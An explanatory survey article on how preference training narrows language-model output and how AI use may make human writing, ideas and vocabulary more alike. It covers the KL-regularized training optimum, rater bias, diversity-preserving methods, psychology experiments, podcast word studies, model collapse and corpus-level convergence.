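After supervised tuning, developers usually add preference training, in which people, or models standing in for them, choose between answers. In the classic form, a separate model learns to predict these choices and gives each answer a score, called the reward. Developers then train the original model to raise its average reward, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

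For a given request, let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, *p*(*y*) the probability after training, and *r*(*y*) the reward. Training tries to maximise

Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − *β* Σ *p*(*y*) ln[*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The constant *β* sets the size of the penalty. The best possible result is

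*p*\*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for *r*(*y*) and put the result into the first expression, which becomes

*β* ln *Z* − *β* Σ *p*(*y*) ln[*p*(*y*) / *p*\*(*y*)]

The remaining sum is the divergence between *p* and *p*\*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical, so the maximum is at *p* = *p*\*.

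If all answers have the same reward, the exponential factor is also the same and cancels out. The probabilities do not change, so preference training does not have to reduce variety among equally good answers.

But small differences in reward can have large effects. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1.0 and 1.1. With *β* = 0.05, a value some researchers have used, the higher-reward answer becomes exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so it appears 88% of the time.

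Equal rewards also preserve any existing imbalance. If a model gives one correct solution 50 times as often as another, rewarding both equally leaves that ratio unchanged. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that common settings, including a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, tend to give training a target concentrated on a narrow range of outputs. Preventing collapse may therefore require changing the target, not just training more carefully towards it.

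### Raters who favour familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the people who rate answers add a further push. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do the same, the reward contains a bonus for text that the base model already considers likely:

*r*(*y*) = *r*true(*y*) + *α* ln *p*₀(*y*)

Here *r*true is how good the answer really is and *α* is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best result gives

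*p*\*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*)^(1 + *α*/*β*) × exp(*r*true(*y*)/*β*)

The bias raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely. For example, three equally good answers might start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If *α* equals *β*, the power is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their total of 0.38 gives the second row of the table.

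| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Bias equal to the penalty (*α* = *β*) | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| Bias four times the penalty (*α* = 4*β*) | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.4 |

To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings, choosing pairs in which both answers had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find the answer with more predictable wording more helpful. The estimated *α* was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

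This is good evidence that ratings favour predictable text, but some of the preference may be deserved, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and clear writing may also be more predictable. The estimates also can't be put straight into the formula for how much variety a model loses, because the loss depends on *β* and on the scale of the rewards in each training run.

### How much each stage narrows the output

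In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, an early study, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared the stages of training using the first LLaMA model. They generated 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. The summaries varied less in both wording and meaning after training on human preferences than after supervised tuning alone. They found no meaningful difference on a broader set of instructions, perhaps because their measures worked poorly on longer answers.

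The formula implies that a larger *β* should keep a model closer to its starting point and so preserve more variety, but when Kirk and colleagues increased *β*, variety fell further. The formula describes the ideal end point of training, which an actual run may not reach.

Studies of newer models start from the base model, and most of them find the largest drop in diversity earlier, at supervised tuning. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity of meaning remained after each stage. The Olmo 3 figures are from Karouzos and colleagues. The figures for Tülu 3, a tuned version of Llama 3.1, are from Zhang, Yu and colleagues and cover only poems, so the rows are not directly comparable.

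| Model | After supervised tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning on further tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 46% | 24% | – |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | 93% |

In Tülu 3, supervised tuning removed more than twice as much of the base model's variety as preference training did. Biased ratings can explain only the loss from preference training, unless a similar bias also affected the choice of sample answers for supervised tuning. Based on Zhang, Yu and colleagues' figures, the bias is probably not the main cause of lost variety in this model, though they call it a fundamental one.

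The order of the stages affects these figures, because a model that has already narrowed has less variety left to lose. Preference training removed 23 points in the Instruct version of Olmo 3 but only 4 in the Think version. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also found that the effect of each stage depended on the training recipe and model size. In its tests, two common methods of preference training narrowed the output by nearly the same amount when applied after the same supervised tuning.

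Fortier and colleagues trace the sameness to the base model, so they doubt that more varied tuning examples would help much. Karouzos and colleagues do recommend more varied examples, although their two main versions of Olmo 3 ended up with similar diversity. The RL-Zero versions are evidence against blaming the base model alone, because they started from the same base model, skipped supervised tuning and preference training, and kept nearly all of its variety.

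Most of the evidence is consistent with the view that the base model largely determines which answer ranks first and post-training determines how far it dominates. Parikh's measurements of Olmo 3.1 32B support this. The overall favourite ranked first in 68% of categories both before and after supervised tuning, but its share of the probability among the leading answers rose from 44% to 58%. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports something similar for requests to choose at random: supervised tuning settled on one of the patterns that the base model could already produce, and later training mostly adjusted the probabilities within it. "Serendipity" appears to be an exception.

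All these studies use open models, because the leading companies rarely publish versions from the middle of training. We can only infer whether the same stages matter most in Claude, GPT or Gemini.

### How much of the loss is a loss of bad answers

A model's answers become less varied when it makes fewer mistakes, and that loss of variety is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues excluded this effect by measuring diversity among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the fall in diversity remained, compared with 57–64% on mathematics problems and less than 10% on one set of programming problems.

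The trade-off is harder to judge for stories, which have no correct answer. By the Vendi Score, 16 stories from the base model were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while 16 from the Think or Instruct version were about as varied as 2.6. But a language model used as a judge rated the Think and Instruct stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero stories were as varied as the base model's and no better.

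### Settings and chat formats

Sampling settings can hide variety that a model has, but they can't easily restore what training has removed. Raising probabilities to the power 2, as in the example of biased raters, has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.5. In principle, a temperature of 2 would reverse this effect. But that temperature would also halve the exponent in exp(*r*true/*β*), the factor that favours better answers, so quality would suffer even in this ideal case. Real systems apply temperature to each word or part of a word, so raising it also makes the text less coherent, as happened in the Llama 2 experiments on temperature.

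*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) found that models kept giving similar answers to open-ended requests even at high temperatures. It attributes part of this similarity to the chat template, the hidden markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. This fits Fortier and colleagues' finding that an assistant-like opening made base models' outputs converge.

Many users can't control the temperature. When Parikh asked for a temperature of 0, which should make a model repeat its top answer, 47 of the 105 model services showed no change in how much their answers varied. Those 47 included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

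Reasoning before answering may also make answers more conventional. Parikh tested 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, and 22 gave answers that were less common without it. Karouzos and colleagues found that turning reasoning off in Olmo 3 Think made its answers less accurate but hardly more varied. Both results can be right, because Parikh measured how closely a model's answers matched those of other models, while Karouzos and colleagues measured how much one model's answers varied.

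### Many people and few models

The concern about many people relying on a few systems comes from research on automated decisions. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when companies screen job applicants with the same or similar software. An applicant wrongly rejected by one company may then be rejected by all of them.

They call this outcome homogenization and measure it with a ratio:

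share of people whom every system rejects / product of the systems' separate rejection rates

Suppose two companies each reject 20% of applicants. If their decisions were unrelated, 4% of applicants would be rejected by both. If 12% are actually rejected by both, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 3.

Bommasani and colleagues predicted that systems built from shared parts would more often fail the same people. To test this, they used US census data to train models that predict outcomes such as employment and health insurance, either on the same people's records or on separate samples. Training on the same records reliably increased the overlap in the models' errors. Building systems on the same pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it to each task. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), by members of the same group, examines 4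 million real job applications screened by one vendor's algorithms and finds clear racial disparities in the outcomes.

This research concerns decisions about people, not the variety of what people write, but similar reasoning applies. If everyone who needed a metaphor for time used the Llama base model from Fortier and colleagues' experiment, with its assistant-like opening, about three in four pairs of people would get the same comparison. If half of them used Olmo 3 instead, at most half of the pairs would match, because Olmo 3 usually compares time to a thief. Using different models helps only when their most common answers differ, and on Parikh's one-word prompts those answers were usually the same.

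### Asking for several answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no access to the model's settings or training. In their method, Verbalized Sampling, the user asks a model for several answers, each with an estimated probability. A request for one joke tends to produce the most typical joke. The researchers argue that when the user asks for a set of jokes with probabilities, the most typical response is a varied set, closer to the range the base model learned.

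In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity of meaning as a plain request. On Tülu 3, it kept about 67% of the base model's diversity after preference training, compared with 24% for a plain request. Users can increase diversity further by asking only for answers with a probability below a threshold such as 10%.

People also noticed a difference. The table shows how they rated pairs of texts, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

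| | One answer per request | Several answers per request | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all the improvement came from asking for several at once. The probabilities seem to have mattered more for poems and stories.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities helped little on simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 93% of the possibilities after a plain request for all of them and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Much of that gap seems to come from where the instruction was placed. The Verbalized Sampling instruction was in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. When the plain request was put there too, GPT-4o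 covered only 76%.

The basic version of Verbalized Sampling lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Two other versions improved quality in the larger models. One told the model to think step by step first, and the other spread the answers over several turns. However, a language model did the scoring, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts asking for something less obvious can also make the most common idea rarer. With either approach, people's work becomes more varied only if they don't all choose the most familiar option.

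### Training that rewards variety

Developers have their own reason to preserve variety. A common way to solve a hard problem is to have a model try it many times and take the most frequent answer, which helps little if every attempt is the same. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3 that each got about 49% of a set of algebra problems right on a single attempt. Taking the most frequent answer raised the score by 15 points for the version with twice the variety among its correct answers, and by 7 points for the other.

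The simplest change is to skip the training stages that narrow the output, but the resulting models perform much worse. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the Think version. Several groups are therefore trying to change what training rewards.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each answer's reward by the model's probability of giving that answer, so that a good but rare answer gets a larger reward. This trains the model to give answers with probabilities proportional to their original rewards. Two answers with rewards of 3 and 1 would appear 75% and 25% of the time, whereas maximising the reward would lead the model to give only the better one.

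GX-Chen and colleagues replace the concentrated target with one that has a peak for each kind of good answer. They report that this improved both diversity and performance in language models and in models that design chemicals.

Other methods teach a model to produce different kinds of answers on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special markers that each call for a different kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026) gives a model a controllable way to reach different correct solutions, and it preserved variety during training on mathematics and code.

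Training that rewards unusual answers suits mathematics and code, because a program can check whether those answers are right. Stories have no such check, so the same reward could encourage strange writing as easily as original writing.

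## Why people keep the model's ideas, and whether the effect lasts

A model that gives different people similar ideas makes their work more alike only if they keep those ideas. In a brainstorming study described by Youngblood and colleagues, people invented a toy from a brick and a fan. The unassisted ideas were all unique, but 94% of the ideas people developed with ChatGPT shared concepts with one another. Nine people independently gave their toy the same name, though they could have rejected the suggestion.

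Psychology has three explanations for why people keep the model's ideas: fixation, anchoring, and cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do some of the thinking. They lead to different predictions about whether the sameness will last after people stop using AI.

### Fixation, anchoring and effort

Fixation occurs when an example limits a person's later ideas, even if they want to get away from it. In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith asked engineering students to design a spill-proof coffee cup and showed some of them an example with a straw and a mouthpiece. The instructions ruled out both features, yet students who had seen the example used them more often than the others. Two years later, Smith and two colleagues had people draw imaginary creatures after seeing examples with four legs, antennae and a tail. People tended to copy these features, even when the researchers asked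 for creatures as different as possible from the examples.

*PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a self-reflection tool for AI users, describes a similar result in design. Novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than those who used an image search or no aid, and they often copied visual elements from the AI's images.

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a given value and adjust too little. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. A model's first draft may have a similar effect if a writer revises it only until it seems good enough, and it remains far from what they would have written alone. Doshi and Hauser name anchoring as one way AI ideas could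 make writers less creative.

A writer who is offloading could think of something else but doesn't find it worth the effort. *PAUSE* cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of retention.

The finished text may look the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes other observations.

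| Explanation | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Fixation | People's own new ideas share features with the AI's example after it has left the screen, even when they try to avoid those features |
| Anchoring | When researchers hand out different drafts at random, each final text stays closer to its own draft than to the others, even if the writer has replaced every sentence |
| Offloading | People spend less time on the work and remember less of it, and their work becomes varied again when originality pays or the tool is gone |

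For text, the evidence so far fits offloading best. Anderson and colleagues found that each person's own list of ideas did not narrow with ChatGPT, although fixation predicts that it would. In the essays Padmakumar and He studied, the extra similarity was in the text the model supplied, not in what people typed themselves. In one of Jo and Raghavan's experiments, everyone brainstormed without AI, and then half got access to it for the writing. The AI-assisted texts were still more alike, so people can converge even after a chance to think of their own ideas.

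Anchoring is harder to rule out. The writers in Jo and Raghavan's study moved steadily away from the AI's first draft but did not recover all the variety of human-only texts. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would getting tired of editing. Assigning drafts at random would help separate the two explanations.

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* argues that "offloading" describes a symptom, not a mechanism. It proposes that regular AI use doesn't reduce mental effort but shifts it, so that people work harder at predicting how the assistant will respond and controlling the surface of the text, and less at judging whether an idea is original. This could explain why they are satisfied with work that resembles everyone else's. It also fits Jo and Raghavan's finding that spending longer on messages to the AI brought story writers no matching gain in diversity.

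### When each writer gains and the group loses

A writer who knows about the overlap may still have a good reason to use AI. As an invented example, suppose 100 writers each receive a score for their story. Each writer who uses AI raises their own score by 0.8 but makes the collection less varied, which lowers every score, including their own, by 0.02.

Each writer gains 0.78 by using AI, whatever the others do. But the losses of 0.02 add up to 2.0 across the group, so each additional user leaves the group 1.2 points worse off overall. If *k* writers use AI, the changes from a starting point without AI are:

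user's score: 0.8 − 0.02*k*

non-user's score: −0.02*k*

group total: 0.8*k* − 100 × 0.02*k* = −1.2*k*

| Writers using AI | Change for each user | Change for each non-user | Change in group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −12 |
| 40 | 0 | −0.8 | −48 |
| 100 | −1.2 | – | −120 |

Once 40 writers use AI, even the users are no better off than if nobody had started. But none of them has a reason to stop, because a writer who stopped alone would fall from 0 to −0.78.

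The dilemma arises only if the benefit to the user is larger than their own share of the harm but smaller than the harm to the whole group. In a group of 30, the total harm would be 0.6, less than the benefit of 0.8, so AI use would leave the group better off. There is also no dilemma if nobody needs the stories to differ, or if AI brings in ideas that the group would not otherwise have had.

The argument also fails where readers reward difference. If a story earned more than 0.78 extra for standing out when written without AI, each writer would do better without AI. If the reward instead grew by 0.02 with each writer who used AI, writers would stop switching to AI once about 39 of them used it. But readers can only reward difference if they see enough stories to notice the overlap.

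Real experiments don't provide the numbers for this calculation. Doshi and Hauser's results are compatible with a dilemma, but they can't show whether the group loses more than its members gain, because readers' ratings and similarity scores have no common unit.

### After people stop using AI

De Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis contains a hint that people's work may not become varied again when they lose access to AI. If so, saving effort is probably not the only reason they keep the AI's ideas.

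*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) has the longest follow-up of the studies described here. The researchers randomly assigned 61 students in China to work with or without ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4. Each day for a week, the students listed unusual uses for an object and solved a product-design problem. Nobody had ChatGPT on the first and last days. About a month after the start, the students listed uses for a sponge, again without AI.

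The students' ideas were more novel and useful when they used ChatGPT. After they stopped using it, according to the paper, their creativity returned to the control group's level, but their ideas remained more alike. The table shows the average similarity of answers in the use-listing task.

| | Never used ChatGPT | Used ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, no AI | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
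| Day 7, no AI | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30, no AI | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The gap on day 30 is a little under half the average gap during the days of AI use. The evidence for this lasting effect is weak, but it would be worrying if it held up, because it would suggest that five short sessions were still affecting people's ideas more than three weeks later. The follow-up was a single task, and its many pairs of answers all came from the same 61 people. The former ChatGPT users' lists also covered more categories on average (5.4 against 4.3), so their answers may have been longer, which can raise a similarity score.

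The paper's results also conflict. A second measure, based on how widely the answers spread out on a two-dimensional map, shows no narrowing on day 7, although the text says it continued. One table shows significantly higher novelty on day 30 for the former ChatGPT users, but the text reports no difference, so we can't be sure that creativity fully reverted either.

Two larger experiments had a much shorter follow-up. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) asked 460 people to think of creative uses for three objects, with two minutes for each. Some had no help, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, and others saw seven strategies, such as ways to combine or adapt things. Everyone then played the game Snake for a minute before thinking of uses for a new object without AI.

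In this final round, people who had seen AI ideas did not differ reliably from those who had worked alone in originality or in the variety of their own lists. People who had seen strategies produced ideas that were less original (p = 0.009) and lists that were less varied (p = 0.017), and their ideas as a group were also more alike. One likely reason is that a strategy can be reused for any object, whereas a use for a tyre is little help with a bottle. If so, advice on how to think could have a more lasting effect than finished ideas, even though it leaves more work to the user.

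The group result is less certain than the individual one. Kumar and colleagues compared the groups by drawing 150 random samples from the same people's ideas. Drawing more samples would make even a chance difference between these groups look statistically significant.

The second experiment, with 640 people, used puzzles with one right answer, such as finding the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" ("book"). People who had received guidance from the AI later solved fewer puzzles alone than people who had never had AI. This is a loss of skill, but puzzles with only one right answer can't measure variety.

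*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of this kind, is mainly about mental effort. It followed 54 people over four months. In three sessions, 18 wrote essays with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools, while electrodes on their heads recorded brain activity. The results fit offloading. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. By the end, they often copied and pasted, as Chow reported in TIME.

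Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which ChatGPT users wrote without tools and people who had written without tools used ChatGPT. When the former ChatGPT users wrote alone, their brain connectivity rose, but not to the level of those who had never used the tools. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* points out that they were rewriting an essay on a topic they had already covered, which may make different demands from writing a new one. Kosmyna told the magazine that the study can't show whether habitual use changes how people think.

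Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a design like the original study's needs about 159 participants. They found that the original paper contradicts itself about which group quoted their own essays more accurately in the final session. They recommend adding participants who use the same tool again on a familiar topic, to separate the effects of switching and practice. The original study is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change in effort, and even weaker evidence about whether people's ideas stay alike.

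AI's influence could also persist because people pass on what they learned from it. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants learned from earlier participants. Three AI agents in the first generation introduced a counterintuitive strategy that only one person in 600 discovered alone. The strategy survived through four later all-human generations.

### ChatGPT's words in speech

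Researchers can look for this influence outside the laboratory by studying spontaneous conversation, because people can't paste a chatbot's text into it. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for words that early ChatGPT models favoured, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". The current version of their study covers about 825,000 episodes from 2017 to April 2026, after software removed those that sounded scripted.

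The researchers estimated how often people would have used "delve" without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than estimated between 13 and 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, although the result for education was not statistically significant. There was no rise in sports podcasts.

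The rise then reversed, and by the latest months of data, "delve" had fallen 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 30% below it in business podcasts. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it once the public recognised it as a sign of AI. Newer GPT models also use it less, and the data can't separate these two causes. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common.

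They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of other tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 of them had noticed anything about its vocabulary. People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree, but chatbots differ in that many people talk to the same few systems.

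Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found a similar change in about 1,000 talks at machine-learning conferences, where speakers used words such as "significant" more often. Speakers often prepare their wording, so some may have been reading text that AI helped to write.

The podcasts and the experiment are good evidence that ChatGPT changed some people's choice of words, but much weaker evidence of homogenization. Speech may even become more varied if some speakers add "delve" to a vocabulary that already includes "explore", and Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in the words ChatGPT uses relatively rarely. The podcast data also don't show which speakers used ChatGPT and which picked up the words from other people or from their reading. The data cover only English-speaking hosts and guests, and their vocabulary is little evidence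 of whether their ideas have converged.

### Models that learn from model-written text

If people absorb AI's habits and publish text that reflects them, developers may train later models on that text. AI also writes web text directly, and the Pew Research Center reported in August 2026 that over a third of the pages added to the web after ChatGPT came out appeared to be at least partly AI-written, according to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026).

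In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied what happens when each new model trains on the output of the one before. In what they called model collapse, rare cases disappeared first, and later models drifted towards a narrow average.

Some of the loss comes from chance alone. Let *H* be the probability that two texts in a training set express different ideas, and suppose that each model trains on *N* texts drawn at random from its predecessor's output. Even if every model reproduces its training set perfectly, the average *H* falls with each generation:

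*H*next = (1 − 1/*N*) × *H*

If each generation of *N* texts is copied at random from the one before, the chance that two texts differ shrinks by a fraction 1/*N* per generation, on average. This is because two new texts have a 1/*N* chance of being copies of the same old one, and are otherwise as likely to differ as any two old texts. In a hypothetical case with 100 texts per generation, half the variety disappears after about 69 generations. An idea that drops out of the training set can't come back.

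Fresh human text changes the outcome. If a share *m* of each training set is new human text, as varied as the original, variety stops falling when it reaches this fraction of its starting value:

[1 − (1 − *m*)²] / [1 − (1 − *m*)² × (1 − 1/*N*)]

With 100 texts per generation, 10% human text preserves about 96% of the variety and 1% preserves about 67%. Research reported by Caswell (2026) in *The internet is full of AI slop* likewise suggests that very small amounts of human data may prevent collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) finds that variety among the models also helps.

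Real training differs from this calculation in two ways, which have opposite effects. Training sets are enormous, so chance alone would remove variety very slowly. But post-trained models favour their most common answers, so each generation could lose rare ideas much faster than by chance.

Simulated people are a poor substitute for new human text. Dong and Yakura asked three families of models to imitate the writers in their metaphor experiment, using the writers' real backgrounds. Every simulated group was less diverse than every human group, and pushing the models for more variety produced only degenerate text. Yakura and colleagues point out that human text may also change if people adopt AI's language. It would then no longer be an independent source of variety.

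Shumailov and colleagues observed collapse in models they trained to study it, so their result does not show that commercial models are collapsing. Developers can keep older human text in their training data and choose what to add. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) leaves open whether the sameness of AI output is temporary or will compound.

Some of the work on how AI affects people's abilities is also theoretical. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which each person has some unaided ability and some work they could not reproduce or check without AI. In each period, they choose how much thinking to hand over to AI and how much to practise. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) formally models how people and AI shape each other. These models help work out what follows from their assumptions, but they do not measure what has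 happened to anyone.

### Knowledge collapse

Andrew Peterson uses the term "knowledge collapse" for a future in which people get their knowledge through AI and so have access to an ever narrower part of what humanity knows. His argument rests on a simulation in which people can learn from AI content that is easy to get or make more effort to consult fuller sources.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) has more mixed findings than the October 2026 news reports about it, which made the danger sound close. One of those reports, *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (Cawley, 2026), described a "vicious cycle" that could cause a global knowledge collapse.

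Wright and colleagues gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They used another model to break the answers into about 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated the effective number of different claims per topic. For comparison, they did the same with up to 40 web pages from a Google search for each topic.

The web pages had an effective number of 3,110 claims per topic, 18.7% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model in the study. A University of Copenhagen press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), incorrectly described GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than Google. The correct figure is 15.7%. The true gap may be larger, because 40 pages do not cover everything a search can find.

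But among models released between late 2022 and 2025, newer ones generally gave more varied information, except for Alibaba's Qwen models. Access to web pages also made the information more varied, though this helped less for topics from some countries. Larger models gave less varied information than smaller ones. For five of the eight non-US countries the researchers checked against Wikipedia, the models' claims reflected the English version significantly more than the local-language one.

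Wright and colleagues measured what models produce, not what people know. A single chatbot answer contains far fewer than 2,621 claims, and people who search may open only one or two of the 40 pages. To observe knowledge collapse, researchers would have to follow what people learn and believe as they move from search to chatbots. If AI-written pages fill the search results, the gap between search and chatbots could close because search has become less varied.

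## Whether published writing has converged, and towards whose style

Participants in most of the experiments described so far had little at stake. To find out whether writing for real purposes has also become more alike, researchers have compared texts from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

These comparisons cover far more text than any experiment, but several, including the study of podcasts, count only how often certain words appear and so don't measure variety.

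### Stories, local news and research abstracts

In a study that Nature Human Behaviour published in August 2026, Sourati and colleagues measured variety directly in more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. About 778,000 of the texts belong to three collections that the researchers followed from January 2018: 318,490 stories from a creative-writing forum on Reddit, 379,583 articles from the US local news network Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer-science papers.

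They scored each text on five features of complexity, including the share of different words, the number of words used only once, and the distance between grammatically linked words. They calculated how much each feature varied among the texts from each month and averaged the five results. A fall in this average variance means that texts have become more alike in complexity, but two equally complex stories may have no plot, opinion or phrase in common.

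To separate a sudden change from a gradual one, the researchers fitted this model to each collection:

variance = *a* + *b* × (time) + *c* × (1 after the release, 0 before) + *d* × (time since the release)

Here *b* is the existing trend, *c* is a jump at ChatGPT's release, and *d* is the change in the trend afterwards.

| | Trend before the release | Jump at the release | Change in the trend afterwards |
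|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected (p = 0.102) | Downward (p < 0.001) |
| Patch news | Slightly upward | Large fall (p < 0.001) | Downward (p = 0.049) |
| Research abstracts | Downward | None detected (p = 0.699) | Downward (p < 0.001) |

Writing varied less in complexity after ChatGPT's release in all three collections, but only Patch shows a sudden drop. The paper's discussion and the press summary in Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) both describe the sudden drop as if it occurred in all three. A gradual decline is easier to attribute to AI than a sudden one, because few people can have been writing with ChatGPT in its first weeks. The Patch data end in November 2023, so their trend after the release is based on only about a year.

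Sourati and colleagues also used a program called Binoculars to estimate how many texts each month were AI-written. They tested whether adding past AI use to the variance's own history improved predictions of the variance. It did for the abstracts (p = 0.036) and the stories (p = 0.002), but not for the news (p = 0.114). This is a Granger causality test, which despite its name tests prediction, not cause. The result for stories is fragile because the test uses the previous 20 months of both series and there were only 83 months of data.

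### What polishing removes

In a separate experiment, Sourati and colleagues had models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts written before ChatGPT. They used GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B, all now old, and gave neutral instructions such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. They report that rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21–50%.

That range covers only the statistically significant falls, and one of those in the main results comes to about 18%. Ten of the 12 main comparisons showed a significant fall. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by 23%. The effect is common but depends on the model and the instruction.

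The models mostly kept the content of the texts they rewrote. In 87% of cases, the embeddings of the original and the rewrite had a similarity above 0.95. High embedding scores are weak evidence by themselves, but four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs and rated their similarity of meaning at an average of 2.97 out of 3. A writer who checks only for meaning would have little reason to object to the changes.

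Polishing also removed clues about the author. The researchers took speeches from the US Congress, student essays, Facebook posts and reactions to news articles by people whose traits they knew. They trained programs to predict those traits from the original texts, then tested them on rewritten versions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many cases a program finds with how often it is right. A perfect score is 1.

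| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Chance | Share of the advantage over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The programs were not very accurate to begin with, so the average fall of about 0.06 is substantial. They lost between a third and a half of their advantage over chance for most traits, and nearly all of it for age. A program trained on polished texts might recover some of this loss by learning to use the clues that remain.

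A further analysis looked for those clues in the rewritten texts themselves. In the originals, women used more negative emotion words than men, by 0.25 standard deviations. After rewriting, the difference was 0.09 and no longer statistically significant. But the link between neuroticism and negative emotion words remained intact, and some of the links the paper counts as weakened hardly changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, but that was enough for it to lose statistical significance.

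### More varied words, less varied ideas

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, examines ideas as well as style in personal statements by 372,793 applicants to four US universities. It compares statements submitted before and after ChatGPT's release, unlike the same group's comparison with GPT-4's essays.

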